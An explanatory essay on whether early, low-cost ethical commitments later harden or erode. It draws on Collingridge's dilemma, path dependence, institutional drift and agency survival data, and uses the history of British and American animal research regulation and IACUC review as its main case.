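# Do low-cost ethical commitments adopted early later lock in or erode?

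## What is an early, low-cost commitment, and what can happen to it?

An early, low-cost commitment is a public promise or rule of restraint that an institution adopts while the harm is still uncertain and keeping the promise requires little sacrifice. Scientific societies, companies and governments have made such commitments, usually about a technology or research practice new enough to worry people. Some grew into law, while others sat untouched for decades or disappeared. Supporters tend to hope that these commitments will provide a basis for stricter rules later, while skeptics expect institutions to abandon them the first time they cost real money.

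An early, low-cost commitment has three features. First, the harm it addresses is uncertain, meaning that informed people disagree about whether it exists or how large it will be. Second, keeping the commitment requires little sacrifice when it is adopted, usually because the limit does not yet bind. A limit binds once it forbids something that people are able to do and want to do, so a ban on an experiment nobody can perform requires no sacrifice. Third, the commitment is public, so outsiders can later compare conduct with words. The same commitment can become harder to keep later, even if its wording stays the same.

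An early example is the set of rules for painful animal experiments that a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science published in 1871, reproduced on the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Vivisection* page. Experimenters were to use an anaesthetic wherever the experiment allowed it and to stop performing painful demonstrations for teaching. Skilled investigators in search of "new truth" could carry on much as before, so they gave up little by following the rules. There was little doubt that the experiments caused pain, but nobody could know how much pain laboratory medicine would later cause.

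In a more recent example, from AI, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models (the learned numbers that make up a model) for as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) called this "small and low-cost". Part of the reason for the promise was that the models might have interests of their own. Long, Sebo and colleagues had argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that this was a realistic possibility for AI systems of the near future, and had urged companies to take "minimal first steps" before the question was settled. They also warned that neglecting a system that matters morally, or caring for one that does not, could do grave harm.

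### Collingridge's dilemma

The classic argument about timing comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. He summarized it as "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted by Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out the steps. To avoid a technology's bad effects, a society has to know what they are and be able to change the technology. Early on, it can change almost anything but knows almost nothing about the effects. By the time it knows them, change is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with lead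 in petrol. Today the damage is plain, but the car is very hard to change.

Late change is hard because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies develop around the first one, so changing it means changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how the dilemma has fared in practice, also describes a political side, in which groups with a stake in the technology's survival gather around it and resist controls.

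An early commitment is meant to take advantage of a time when committing is easy, but that is also when people know least about what the rule should forbid. Collingridge's remedy was "corrigibility", which means preferring choices whose mistakes decision-makers can discover quickly and repair at little expense. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, stress that he meant this broadly, to include keeping several technical options open and debating a technology long after it is established. This is sensible enough advice about machines, but it is awkward to apply to promises, because a promise that is easy to correct is also easy to drop.

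Croy doubts that the advice to keep technologies corrigible helps much, even with machines. Corrigibility costs money, and a developer who accepts the principle still doesn't know how much to spend on it. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. Croy thinks that for most technologies, our predictions are reliable to a degree, which leaves us somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late.

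The record since 1980 mostly supports that. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that regulators succeeded where a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, such as through a known pollutant, and where engineers could build precaution into a system run by competent organisations, as with nuclear plants and airliners. It places AI in a less encouraging group with nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Each of these labels covers such a mix of methods that a rule aimed at the label can easily miss the risk.

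### Six outcomes

After adoption a commitment can go six ways, and the same commitment may go several of them in turn.

Supporters of an early commitment hope it will act as a *ratchet*, in which each revision widens or tightens the commitment and few revisions reverse it. The American guide to the care of laboratory animals looks like one. It first appeared in 1963 and went through six or more revisions, according to *Ethics of animal research in human disease remediation, its institutional teaching*, and the 1985 edition told institutions to appoint Institutional Animal Care and Use Committees (IACUCs) to review research. But if the first rule protected something that needed no protection, each revision that widens or tightens it makes the mistake worse.

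*Fossilisation* means that the text stays in force unchanged while the activity it governs changes. Political scientists call a closely related idea drift. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, illustrate it with the US federal minimum wage. The law does not index the wage to inflation, so its value falls as prices rise unless Congress passes a new law. Drift in their sense is deliberate, and those who benefit from it need only block the update. Fossilisation also covers neglect, which can be hard to tell from deliberate drift from the outside.

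In *hollowing out*, a rule and its procedures survive but no longer change what people do. Technology assessment and environmental impact assessment began as ways to inform decisions before a technology or project went ahead. *Social Control of Technological Risks* concludes that they rarely did so, and that they either turned to easier questions or became largely procedural requirements. Unlike a fossilised rule, which may still restrain the old activity it describes, a hollow rule applies to what people are doing now but has no effect on it.

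A commitment can also end. *Open repeal* is a public decision with stated reasons. In *quiet dropping*, the commitment lapses or disappears without an announced decision or a stated reason. In *Policy dismantling at EU level*, Gravey and Jordan use a scheme by Michael Bauer and Christoph Knill that separates such cases by whether anyone decided to dismantle the policy and whether politicians wanted the public to notice. A hidden decision may transfer the policy, for instance to another level of government. When nobody decides to dismantle the policy and nobody publicises the change, protection shrinks because officials fail to adjust it to new conditions, which is the same thing as fossilisation.

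The remaining combination, loud talk of repeal with no decision behind it, can mislead anyone counting repeals. In 1992 the British government listed 37 European directives and regulations that it wanted to cut back. It asked to repeal one environmental directive, on shellfish waters, and to weaken five other environmental directives. But Gravey and Jordan found little significant dismantling of EU environmental law from 1992 to 2016, and they cite earlier work in which some of the targeted policies became stricter.

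*Conversion* is the use of an existing body or rule for a purpose its makers did not have in mind. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 to break up business trusts. As Hacker and colleagues recount, corporations then persuaded federal courts that union organising was a restraint of trade, and used the act against the unions. Conversion can also be benign. For example, a committee that has run out of work might take on another useful task.

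### Text, scope and practice

Those labels are easy to misapply, because one part of a commitment can harden while another weakens. Anyone tracking a commitment has to follow its text (the words in force), its scope (which activities and people the words cover) and its practice (what people do differently because of them). With the minimum wage, the text stays the same while its effect on pay declines. The 1871 rules were strict about demonstrations in front of students and much looser about original research.

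In American laboratories in the 1960s, written standards for animal care rose, but practice did not keep up. *Havens of mercy*, a history of how Americans governed the movement of dogs, including into research, notes that an accreditation body for animal laboratories followed the 1963 guide within two years. But the cardiologist Helen Taussig told a congressional hearing that when medical institutes applied for federal money, their requests for better animal quarters were "likely to be knocked off the bill".

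Sometimes a practice continues after the text that established it is repealed. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) gives the example of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress abolished in 1995, creating a Surface Transportation Board to take over its remaining functions. A list of abolished bodies would include the Commission, though a shipper with a complaint about a railway might have noticed little more than a change of name.

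Practice is the hardest of the three to observe. Lenschow et al. (2020) advise scholars of EU environmental policy to look closely at implementing measures and enforcement patterns, where subtler shifts show up. Voluntary promises often have no enforcement record. The best substitute is probably a decision that went against somebody's wishes, such as refusing an experiment or delaying a product. If years pass without one, the commitment may have stopped binding anyone, or may never have started to, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

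### Erosion or learning

People who adopted a precaution before they understood the risk should loosen it if the danger turns out to be small, and doing so is learning rather than backsliding. A commitment erodes when people loosen it because compliance has become more burdensome, without any new evidence about the risk.

Erosion in this sense may sometimes be reasonable. Croy argues that safeguards are worth their cost only if the likely mistakes are bad enough, and on that logic a steep enough rise in cost can justify a looser rule even when the risk has stayed the same. But an institution that loosens its rule for this reason was promising restraint only while it cost little, as the sceptics suspected, and outsiders should trust its next promise less.

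The bigger difficulty is that evidence about a technology and the cost of keeping a commitment tend to grow together. Collingridge's argument implies this, because people build careers and businesses on a technology during the same years that reveal its effects. Most relaxations will therefore follow increases in both, and the order of events alone will reveal little about which one prompted the change. Cost can also distort the evidence. *Social Control of Technological Risks* draws on work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters about natural resources such as fisheries. Where nobody knows how much fishing a fishery can sustain, political pressure favours the optimistic answer, and boats overfish despite laws meant to stop them. An institution can thus sincerely cite a lower estimate of risk that the cost of compliance helped to produce.

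The ambiguity is hard to resolve in the case of recombinant DNA research, the splicing of genetic material from different organisms. In the 1970s scientists paused the work while experts assessed the danger, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules, and no catastrophe followed. The same article offers two readings without choosing between them. Either this was responsible risk assessment, or the experts knew so little that the assessment was closer to a ritual and the decision to go ahead was a lucky gamble. The absence of a catastrophe does little to show which is right, because when a harm is very large but very unlikely, we would expect a few decades without one under either reading.

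Some signs help distinguish learning from erosion when an institution loosens a rule. Learning is more likely if the institution said beforehand what findings would justify a looser rule, and if the findings came from people with nothing to gain. It is less likely if the institution dropped only the burdensome parts of the commitment. A review is also fair only if it could have led to a stricter rule.

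### What a handful of cases can prove

A few well-documented histories can show that an outcome is possible and in what order things happened. A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that such promises always last, or that they never do. But a handful of cases can't show how often each outcome occurs, and they are weak evidence about causes if they were chosen for how they ended.

*How the cases you choose affect the answers you get* (Geddes, 1990) gives a worked example of that last problem. Scholars of fast-growing economies had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all tightly controlled their workers, and many concluded that labour repression helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries on a four-point scale of repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. The theory fit a group of East Asian countries well, with repression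 statistically accounting for 56 percent of the variation in growth. In the wider sample, which included slow growers, it accounted for 7 percent, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Someone who studied only commitments that became law could make the same mistake. They might find a standing committee behind every one, but they would not know whether committees help commitments become law until they had checked whether the failed commitments had committees too.

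The failures are also often hard to find. Waldner and Smith point out in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* that a researcher can include every existing case and still get a skewed answer if the factor under study affected which cases survived.

Two studies of US federal agencies suggest how much leaving out short-lived cases can distort survival estimates. Lewis counted agencies created between 1946 and 1997, including the short-lived ones, and found that 251 of 426 had ended, or 59 percent (the article prints 62). Herbert Kaufman had examined 421 agencies in 1976 and found that only 27 had ended, which fitted the common belief that agencies almost never end, but his data excluded any agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973.

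Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. Kaufman looked only at executive departments, and Lewis counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and function had all changed, even if some of its staff and duties remained. Neither figure measures how often promises end. A promise usually lacks the budget and statute that make an agency awkward to abolish, so if anything, one would guess that promises end more often than agencies do.

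Lewis could do the count because the *United States Government Manual* has an appendix of agencies terminated since 1933. There is no comparable register for promises of restraint. An open repeal tends to make the news, but a commitment dropped quietly leaves very little record, so the famous cases make early commitments look more durable than they are.

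## Why do some commitments become hard to undo while others wear away?

Social scientists usually explain why a rule becomes hard to undo by *increasing returns*, a process in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely. The economist W. Brian Arthur used the idea in the 1980s to explain why markets sometimes settle on one technology and stay with it. Political scientists later applied it to laws and institutions, often under the name *path dependence*. It plausibly explains why a commitment might last, but a promise of restraint differs from a technology in ways that make it easier to abandon.

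### Arthur's urn

The usual illustration is an urn. In the Economics Network's *History Matters*, the urn starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full.

Suppose the first ball drawn is red. The urn now holds two reds and one blue, which raises red's share from 50 to 67 percent and gives red a three in four chance of being the majority in the long run. Much later, when the urn holds fifty of each colour, one more red raises its share by only half a percentage point. The proportions therefore settle down, and the first few draws have the most influence on where they settle. Before the first draw, every final share is equally likely, so nobody can predict the result.

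In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) modelled buyers who arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Half the buyers prefer one technology and half prefer the other. If chance puts one far enough ahead, its improvements outweigh the preferences of buyers who would have chosen its rival, and every later buyer picks the leader. The winner need not be the better technology, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it.

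People who favour early commitments are in effect hoping for this second kind of process, in which a modest rule gains an early lead and the alternative disappears. If rules develop this way, a weak rule adopted today could be worth more than a strict one adopted in ten years. But the process favours whatever came first, so a loophole in the first version would also become hard to remove.

### Where the stickiness comes from

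Arthur listed four conditions that produce increasing returns: high set-up costs, learning by use, benefits from doing what others do, and self-fulfilling expectations. Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) argued that politics meets these conditions at least as often as markets do, and that political paths are often harder to leave.

One reason is that rules gain constituencies, meaning people whose work, status or protection depends on them. Organising such a group is hard at first and easier later, so groups that survive the start tend to persist. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1 percent of the population (or half that, for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least five decades. But Skocpol's list leaves out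 every association that never grew large, so it is weak evidence about a small group that has just formed around a new rule.

Compliance also leaves behind investments such as trained staff, forms and software. Economists would call the money spent on these a sunk cost and advise a decision-maker to ignore it. Pierson dislikes the term because the investments still make the existing arrangement cheaper to run than a new one would be to build. This argument works well for keyboards and pension systems, but I think it is much weaker for promises of restraint.

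A company can give up a promise not to do something without finding a replacement, which it would need if it gave up a technology.

Shared expectations also affect whether a commitment lasts. A scientist whose funder, university and journals all ask for ethical approval gains little if only one of them stops asking. But shared expectations can weaken a commitment too, since people who expect everyone else to quit have a reason to quit first.

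Veto points, the stages of a decision at which somebody can block a change, also make commitments hard to undo. Amending the US Constitution takes several supermajorities, and some European Union decisions need unanimity. Lawmakers often build such obstacles to protect their work from whoever wins the next election. Pierson quotes the political scientist Terry Moe's observation that they "purposely create structures that even they cannot control". A voluntary company policy usually has only one veto point, the management that wrote it.

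Pierson also counts politicians' short time horizons as a source of lock-in, because the disadvantages of switching come immediately and the benefits come later. His example is David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who declined to spend political capital on Social Security's long-term finances because they were "some other guy's problem". Commitments to restraint often have the opposite timing. Dropping a safety rule brings an immediate gain, while any harm comes later, so the same short-sightedness that discourages pension reform might make a politician willing to drop the rule.

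### Wearing away without repeal

Veto points protect the text of a rule, so opponents who cannot repeal it look for other ways to weaken it. Jacob Hacker (2004) described one of these, called drift, in the American welfare state. Conservatives mostly failed to repeal the big social programmes, but nobody updated the programmes, so they covered a shrinking share of the risks that families faced. The value of the minimum wage falls through the same process.

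James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen describe drift as one of four modes of gradual change in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010). In displacement, new rules replace the old ones. In layering, lawmakers add new rules while the old ones stay in force. In conversion, existing rules are put to a new use, as when courts turned the Sherman Act against unions. Mahoney and Thelen expect the mode to depend on whether a rule's defenders can block a formal change and how much freedom people have in interpreting or enforcing the rule.

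| | Little freedom in applying the rule | Much freedom in applying the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders can block formal change** | Layering | Drift |
| **Defenders cannot block formal change** | Displacement | Conversion |

Early commitments tend to be vague because the people who write them know little about the harm, and vague wording leaves a lot of freedom in applying them. If Mahoney and Thelen are right, making a vague commitment hard to repeal will mostly produce drift, in which the text stays in place but loses much of its effect.

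Organisations can also appear to follow a rule while keeping it separate from their daily work. John Meyer and Brian Rowan called this "decoupling" in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders consider them proper, whether or not the structures help with the work. Close inspection would expose the gap, so these organisations inspect lightly and assume people are acting in good faith.

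Lauren Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) used a survey of 346 American organisations to study how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned discrimination in employment but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Many set up equal-opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination policies, which were visible signs of compliance but did not by themselves change who got hired or promoted. Edelman thought the offices still mattered, because the people who staffed them went on to shape what compliance meant inside the organisation. A new ethics office could therefore give a commitment defenders inside the organisation or become a substitute for keeping it, and outsiders would struggle to tell which in its first year.

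Competition can wear away even sincere commitments. Pierson points out that political institutions rarely have rivals ready to take their "customers" when they perform badly. Companies do, so a firm that accepts a delay or an expense to keep a promise may lose business to one that does not. Each firm that abandons the promise then makes it more expensive for the rest to keep, so increasing returns work against the commitment. Voluntary environmental programmes face a version of this problem, since a member that pollutes as before can still share in the group's good reputation. Moral licensing, a psychological effect in which a first good deed leaves people feeling entitled to skip the next, may also weaken commitments.

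### A simple model of keeping and quitting

These forces fit into a small model. Each year an institution weighs the cost of keeping a commitment (C) against the benefit it still gets from keeping it (B), such as customers' trust, and the exit cost (E), which is what it would lose by leaving. It keeps the commitment as long as

C < B + E.

All three are yearly amounts, so a one-off loss of reputation has to be spread over the years it would affect the institution.

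Suppose a commitment brings no continuing benefit. Keeping it costs 1 in the first year, and that cost grows by 50 percent a year as it begins to restrict what the adopter can do. Abandoning it would cost 2 in the first year, and that cost grows by 20 percent a year.

| Years after adoption | Cost of keeping | Exit cost, growing 20% a year | Exit cost, growing 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
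| 1 | 1.50 | 2.40 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.88 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 3.46 | 6.75 |
| 4 | 5.06 | 4.15 | 10.13 |

If leaving a commitment at first costs an institution twice as much as keeping it, the growth of the two costs determines whether the institution stays. When the cost of keeping the commitment grows by 50 percent a year and the exit cost by 20 percent, the cost of keeping it overtakes the exit cost after ln(2) ÷ ln(1.5/1.2), or about 3.1 years. If the exit cost also grows by 50 percent a year, it stays at twice the cost of keeping the commitment and the institution never leaves.

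The exit cost's growth rate matters more here than its starting value. Doubling the initial cost from 2 to 4 makes the commitment last 3.1 years longer, while keeping it at 2 and raising its growth from 20 to 40 percent a year adds about seven years. So an impressive launch probably helps a commitment less than a constituency that grows along with the industry.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, built a more careful model of the same kind for government agencies. In it, politicians do not know at first whether an agency is any good, and they learn mainly from rare, damaging failures. Because closing an agency is expensive and very hard to reverse, there is value in waiting for more information. The same probably applies to promises, since an institution that drops one can make it again, but fewer people will believe it.

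The simple model's main weakness is that it only lets an institution keep a commitment or quit it. An institution can also reduce C by complying less, and if nobody notices, it incurs no exit cost. Raising the penalty for open withdrawal without improving inspection may therefore encourage institutions to comply less while officially keeping the commitment. A high exit cost is better evidence that a commitment will stay on the books than that the institution will continue to follow it.

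### How long agencies and programmes last

Most of the survival statistics concern American federal agencies and programmes, which leave better records than promises do. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) reports that 15 percent of the agencies in Herbert Kaufman's sample that existed in 1923 no longer existed by 1973, even though the sample favoured long-lived bodies.

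Lewis also estimated what changed an agency's risk of ending in any given year. Agencies created by statute had about half the risk of those created by executive action. The risk was about 67 percent higher when the president came from a different party than the president at the agency's founding, and it roughly doubled when one party held both the White House and Congress. Congress tends to legislate for things that already have support, and that support might have kept many of the statutory agencies alive anyway, so writing a commitment into law may not by itself halve its risk of ending.

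Boin and colleagues reduced this problem by studying 63 bodies created in Franklin Roosevelt's first term, all under the same president and in the same economic crisis. Sixteen still existed in 2007. By then, the bodies created by law had lasted 37 years on average, against 23 for the rest, and the eight created by executive or departmental order had averaged 8.5. Of the bodies that ended, 83 percent did so when Roosevelt's own party, the Democrats, held both the presidency and Congress, so political opponents were not the main cause.

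Programmes are not permanent either. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) followed federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003 and found that restructuring and termination were both common, especially once the partisan make-up of Congress had shifted from what it was when the programme passed. In a Niskanen Center interview, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said they estimated that a programme had a 4 to 5 percent chance of "mutating or dying" in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths of programmes would change substantially or end within a decade.

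The evidence on agencies' ages gives the lock-in account some support. The economist Anthony Downs argued that an agency is most vulnerable just after its creation and grows safer from then on. Carpenter and Lewis found instead that the risk of termination rises at first, peaks about five years after creation and then falls, which fits their view that politicians need time to learn before they act. The New Deal bodies also tended to end early or last for decades, with 19 lasting five years or less and 20 lasting at least fifty.

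However, a falling risk does not prove that individual agencies become harder to end. Suppose half the agencies in a group have a 20 percent chance of ending each year, half have a 1 percent chance, and these chances never change. The group loses about 10 percent of its members in the first year. After ten years most of the fragile agencies have gone, so the yearly loss is down to about 3 percent, even though no surviving agency has become more secure. Something like this probably happened in the New Deal, where the eight emergency relief bodies lasted about eight years on average and the others about 31.

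### Does lock-in explain too much?

Critics of path dependence make the related complaint that scholars find something that has lasted and then call it locked in. Page (2006) observed in *Path Dependence* that the concept had spread to almost any process in which someone could "find or claim evidence of increasing returns".

The best-known dispute is about the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David argued in 1985 that typists and employers had locked each other into an inferior layout, because typists learned the keyboard that offices owned and offices bought the one that typists knew. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was little good evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Some of the most quoted results in favour of the rival Dvorak layout came from wartime Navy trials that probably involved August Dvorak himself. A government test in 1956 found no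 advantage in retraining typists to use Dvorak. If QWERTY was about as good as Dvorak, lock-in isn't needed to explain its survival.

In a 1995 article the same two economists objected more generally that lock-in matters only when it is "remediable", meaning that people could feasibly have chosen better with what they knew at the time. They thought such cases were rare in markets, because investors who spot a better long-run option can profit by backing it. Pierson accepts that this argument has some force for products, but says it is much weaker in politics, where nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital for one. He adds that a historian explaining how a country got where it is has no reason to ignore mistakes that nobody could have foreseen.

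That last reply is less useful to people drafting a commitment now than to historians, because drafters need to know in advance which early choices will become hard to undo, and the theory mostly identifies them afterwards. The theory can still make testable predictions. If increasing returns protect a commitment, attempts to reverse it should meet more resistance as its constituency grows, and the commitment should survive some rises in cost that would have ended it earlier.

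A low-cost commitment may last simply because keeping it never requires giving anything up, and this explanation has to be ruled out before its survival is attributed to lock-in. If that was true of a promise kept for forty years, even a slight obstacle to abandoning it would have been enough to preserve it. Its age would then be no evidence of lock-in, and the useful observations would begin only when the promise started to prevent something its maker wanted to do.

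## What became of the committees that oversee animal research?

Britain passed the world's first law regulating experiments on live animals in 1876 and kept it, mostly unchanged, for 110 years. The United States started much later, with a law meant to stop pet theft, and kept adding requirements, including a review committee wherever researchers use certain species or receive federal health funding. Neither history is purely one of lock-in or erosion.

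### A Victorian law that lasted until 1986

Britain's Cruelty to Animals Act came five years after the British Association's voluntary rules. Anyone planning an experiment "calculated to give pain" needed a licence from the Home Office, the interior ministry. Working without anaesthetic, or letting the animal wake up afterwards, also required a certificate signed by senior scientists. Hamilton notes in *On the Cruelty to Animals Act, 15 August 1876* that opponents nicknamed the law the "Vivisector's Charter" because it licensed the practice they wanted Parliament to ban.

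The lawyers who drafted the Act had physiology in mind. Within a generation most experiments were injections, often to study an infection or test a remedy, and the Act made no provision for them. Paget (1904), who defended the research, explained the problem in *What We Owe to Experiments on Animals*. Officials could not exempt an injection as painless, because the disease that followed might hurt, and nobody could keep an animal under anaesthetic for the weeks a disease might take. So they put injections under the certificate for experiments without anaesthetics. England and Scotland recorded 14,906 experiments in 1902, 12,776 of them under that certificate. Paget complained that campaigners used the certificate to mislead the public.

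The Home Office coped by changing what it could without Parliament. It reworded a certificate and attached new conditions to licences, such as the use of antiseptics in some operations. In the early decades it had three inspectors for England, Scotland and Ireland, who had no power to prosecute. They were reluctant to report suffering and paid more attention to breaches of procedure, but they also advised researchers on how to comply.

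In 1965 a government committee under Sir Sydney Littlewood concluded that the Act had not kept up with modern science, as an MP reminded ministers in Hansard (1965), the record of Parliament. By 1969 experiments had passed 5 million a year, and Merlyn Rees, a Home Office minister, agreed that the Act needed replacing. Hansard (1969) records him telling MPs that cost was not the obstacle, but that the bill would be "enormously long" and other business came first. In Hansard (1977) an MP doubted that 14 inspectors could check more than 5 million experiments, and in Hansard (1979) another pointed out that transplanting tumours between animals seemed to fall outside the Act.

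The Act seems to have gone unreformed through neglect. Ministers conceded the problem, but other bills always took priority. The Home Office's flexibility probably prolonged the delay, since ministers might have made time for a bill sooner if the Act had been failing badly. A written answer in Hansard lists 23 of Littlewood's recommendations that officials had carried out, at least in part, without new legislation, and Rees could point out that Littlewood's own committee thought the law had been generally effective.

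The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act replaced the old law in 1986. Researchers now needed a licence for each project as well as a personal one, and they had to show that they had considered alternatives to live animals. The Act also covered work that the old law had missed, including the tumour transplants. The Home Secretary, Douglas Hurd, said when introducing it, "It bans hardly anything, but it controls everything" (Hansard, 1986). A backbencher objected that it banned so little.

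The same debates give a reason not to judge such laws by animal numbers. According to Hansard, the number of procedures had fallen by about 2 million over the previous decade, while the Victorian Act was still in force.

### How American committees became compulsory

Congress passed the Laboratory Animal Welfare Act in 1966, after *Life* magazine exposed dealers who stole pets and sold them to laboratories. The law covered the sale, transport and handling of dogs, cats, monkeys, guinea pigs, hamsters and rabbits. It applied only to laboratories that took government money or bought cats or dogs across state lines (Library of Congress, 2022). The law placed little burden on most researchers, since it concerned where their animals came from far more than what they did with them.

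Later amendments mostly widened the law. In 1970 Congress extended the definition of "animal" to warm-blooded species in general, except livestock. In 1976 it required federal agencies that used laboratory animals to show that they complied.

Committees first developed outside the Act. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had its own animal care committee by 1972, and under a 1979 policy the institutions it funded promised in writing to provide good care. *Institutional and Self-Regulation of Animal Use*, a chapter of a mid-1980s federal report, describes a two-page model document for these promises, in which an institution gave a "commitment to comply".

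In 1981 Alex Pacheco, a founder of People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), documented the condition of 17 macaques in a laboratory in Silver Spring, Maryland. Police raided the laboratory, the first such raid in the country. A court convicted the researcher, Edward Taub, on six counts, but he won on appeal. NIH ended his funding. His research later contributed to stroke treatment.

NIH responded to public pressure by checking whether its voluntary system worked. In 1983 its teams visited ten institutions, giving each at least a month's notice. They saw no abuse, and NIH concluded that voluntary compliance was realistic and regular inspections were unnecessary. Animal welfare groups objected to the small sample and the advance warning. NIH still recommended defining the committees' duties more precisely and suggested adding a member from outside the institution.

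By the end of 1985, compliance was no longer voluntary. The Health Research Extension Act required committees at institutions that did animal research with money from the Public Health Service, NIH's parent body. An amendment to the 1966 law, by then called the Animal Welfare Act, required them at the laboratories that law covered. Under the revised Public Health Service policy, a committee could withhold approval from an experiment or suspend one already under way, and the model document grew to seven pages.

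The early promises led to stricter rules, but the two biggest steps, in 1966 and 1985, each followed a public scandal, and NIH's own review had found no need for inspections. The voluntary committees may have contributed mainly by giving Congress an existing arrangement that it could make compulsory when it wanted to act.

Making oversight compulsory also created jobs. In ICARE's *History of US Animal Welfare Oversight* (2021), a panel of former officials, John Miller recalled joining the NIH oversight office in the mid-1980s as its only veterinary officer. By 1990 there was an animal welfare division with six professionals and three secretaries, and Miller attributed the funding to higher public visibility. Every institution with a committee needed someone to run it, and a university that lost approval could now lose its federal grants. The rule therefore gained a constituency with an unusually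 strong reason to keep the paperwork in order.

### One protocol on its way through

Some writers on AI welfare want to borrow the model of the institutional animal care and use committee (IACUC). Under the Animal Welfare Act, an IACUC needs at least three members: a chair, a veterinarian and someone with no other tie to the institution. Public Health Service policy sets the minimum at five, including a scientist who works with animals and a person whose main concerns lie outside science, such as a lawyer or a member of the clergy. The head of the institution appoints all the members. *Introduction to Animal Care and Use Committees* (Allen and Crawford, 1999) cites a survey of 477 facilities in which most committees had seven members and the largest had fifty.

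Suppose a scientist wants to test a painkiller on rabbits after surgery. The scientist first writes a protocol, a detailed plan of the experiment. In it, the scientist has to justify using animals at all, choosing rabbits, and the number of rabbits. The scientist also has to explain how the team will limit pain and how it searched for less painful methods, usually by listing the databases and keywords it used. Finally, the scientist has to give an assurance that the work does not needlessly repeat an earlier study.

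The chair can send the protocol to one qualified member or to the whole committee. The single reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or pass it on to the full committee, but only a majority vote at a meeting with a quorum can reject it. Any member may call for a full discussion, and a member with a conflicting interest may not vote.

If the committee refuses, nobody at the institution can overrule it. If it approves, the scientist can start work. Committee members inspect the animal rooms every six months, and inspectors from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which enforces the Act, visit at least once a year.

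Allen and Crawford, who worked for the USDA's library, warned readers against mistaking an IACUC for an animal welfare committee. They thought a committee judging on welfare alone would have to reject most protocols. An IACUC's job is to protect animals as far as it can without giving up a valid scientific aim, so the low number of refusals is partly by design.

### The gap for rats, mice and birds

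The Act's widest gap concerns the animals that laboratories use most. The 1970 amendment let the Secretary of Agriculture decide which warm-blooded animals the Act covered, and the department left out rats, mice and birds. The National Research Council's *Regulation of Animal Research* (2004) attributes this mainly to a lack of inspectors for all the additional laboratories that would have needed inspection.

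Campaigners challenged the exclusion in court for years. In 1999 the Alternatives Research and Development Foundation, a group that promotes non-animal methods, sued the department, which settled in 2000 by agreeing to start writing rules for rats, mice and birds. Research organisations lobbied against this, and Congress denied the department money for the work. In 2002 Senator Jesse Helms added an amendment to a farm bill that removed rats, mice and birds "bred for use in research" from the Act's definition of an animal.

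Before the lawsuit, a Secretary of Agriculture with more money and a different view could have closed the gap by regulation. Now only Congress can, because when the campaigners challenged a weakness in the exclusion, their opponents responded by getting the exclusion put in statute. Codification protected the loophole here, whereas hopeful accounts of early commitments usually present it as the stage that makes a promise secure.

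Nobody knows how many animals the gap leaves out, because laboratories do not have to report them to the department. In 2021 Larry Carbone, a laboratory animal veterinarian, extrapolated from the records of a group of large institutions and estimated the number at about 111 million rats and mice a year. Other estimates range from roughly 10 million to 25 million. Carbone's critics doubted that large universities with many rodents were representative of the whole country. About 800,000 animals a year were counted under the Act at the time, so even by the lowest estimate it leaves out more than nine in ten laboratory animals.

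Public Health Service policy covers every vertebrate, including those outside the Act, so an IACUC must still review research on mice at a university with federal health grants. But some private companies and small colleges use only rats, mice and birds and receive no such grants, so neither the Act nor the policy applies to them. According to Pippin and colleagues, in *Institutional animal care and use committees*, researchers who use animals the Act leaves out also have no duty to consider alternatives to painful procedures.

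### Do the committees change anything?

The best-known test of the committees checked whether two of them would reach the same decision on the same protocol. Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, recruited a random sample of 50 IACUCs. Each submitted three protocols on animal behaviour that it had recently reviewed, and another committee in the study then reviewed them. The two sets of decisions were statistically unrelated. When one committee had disapproved a protocol, the other usually approved it.

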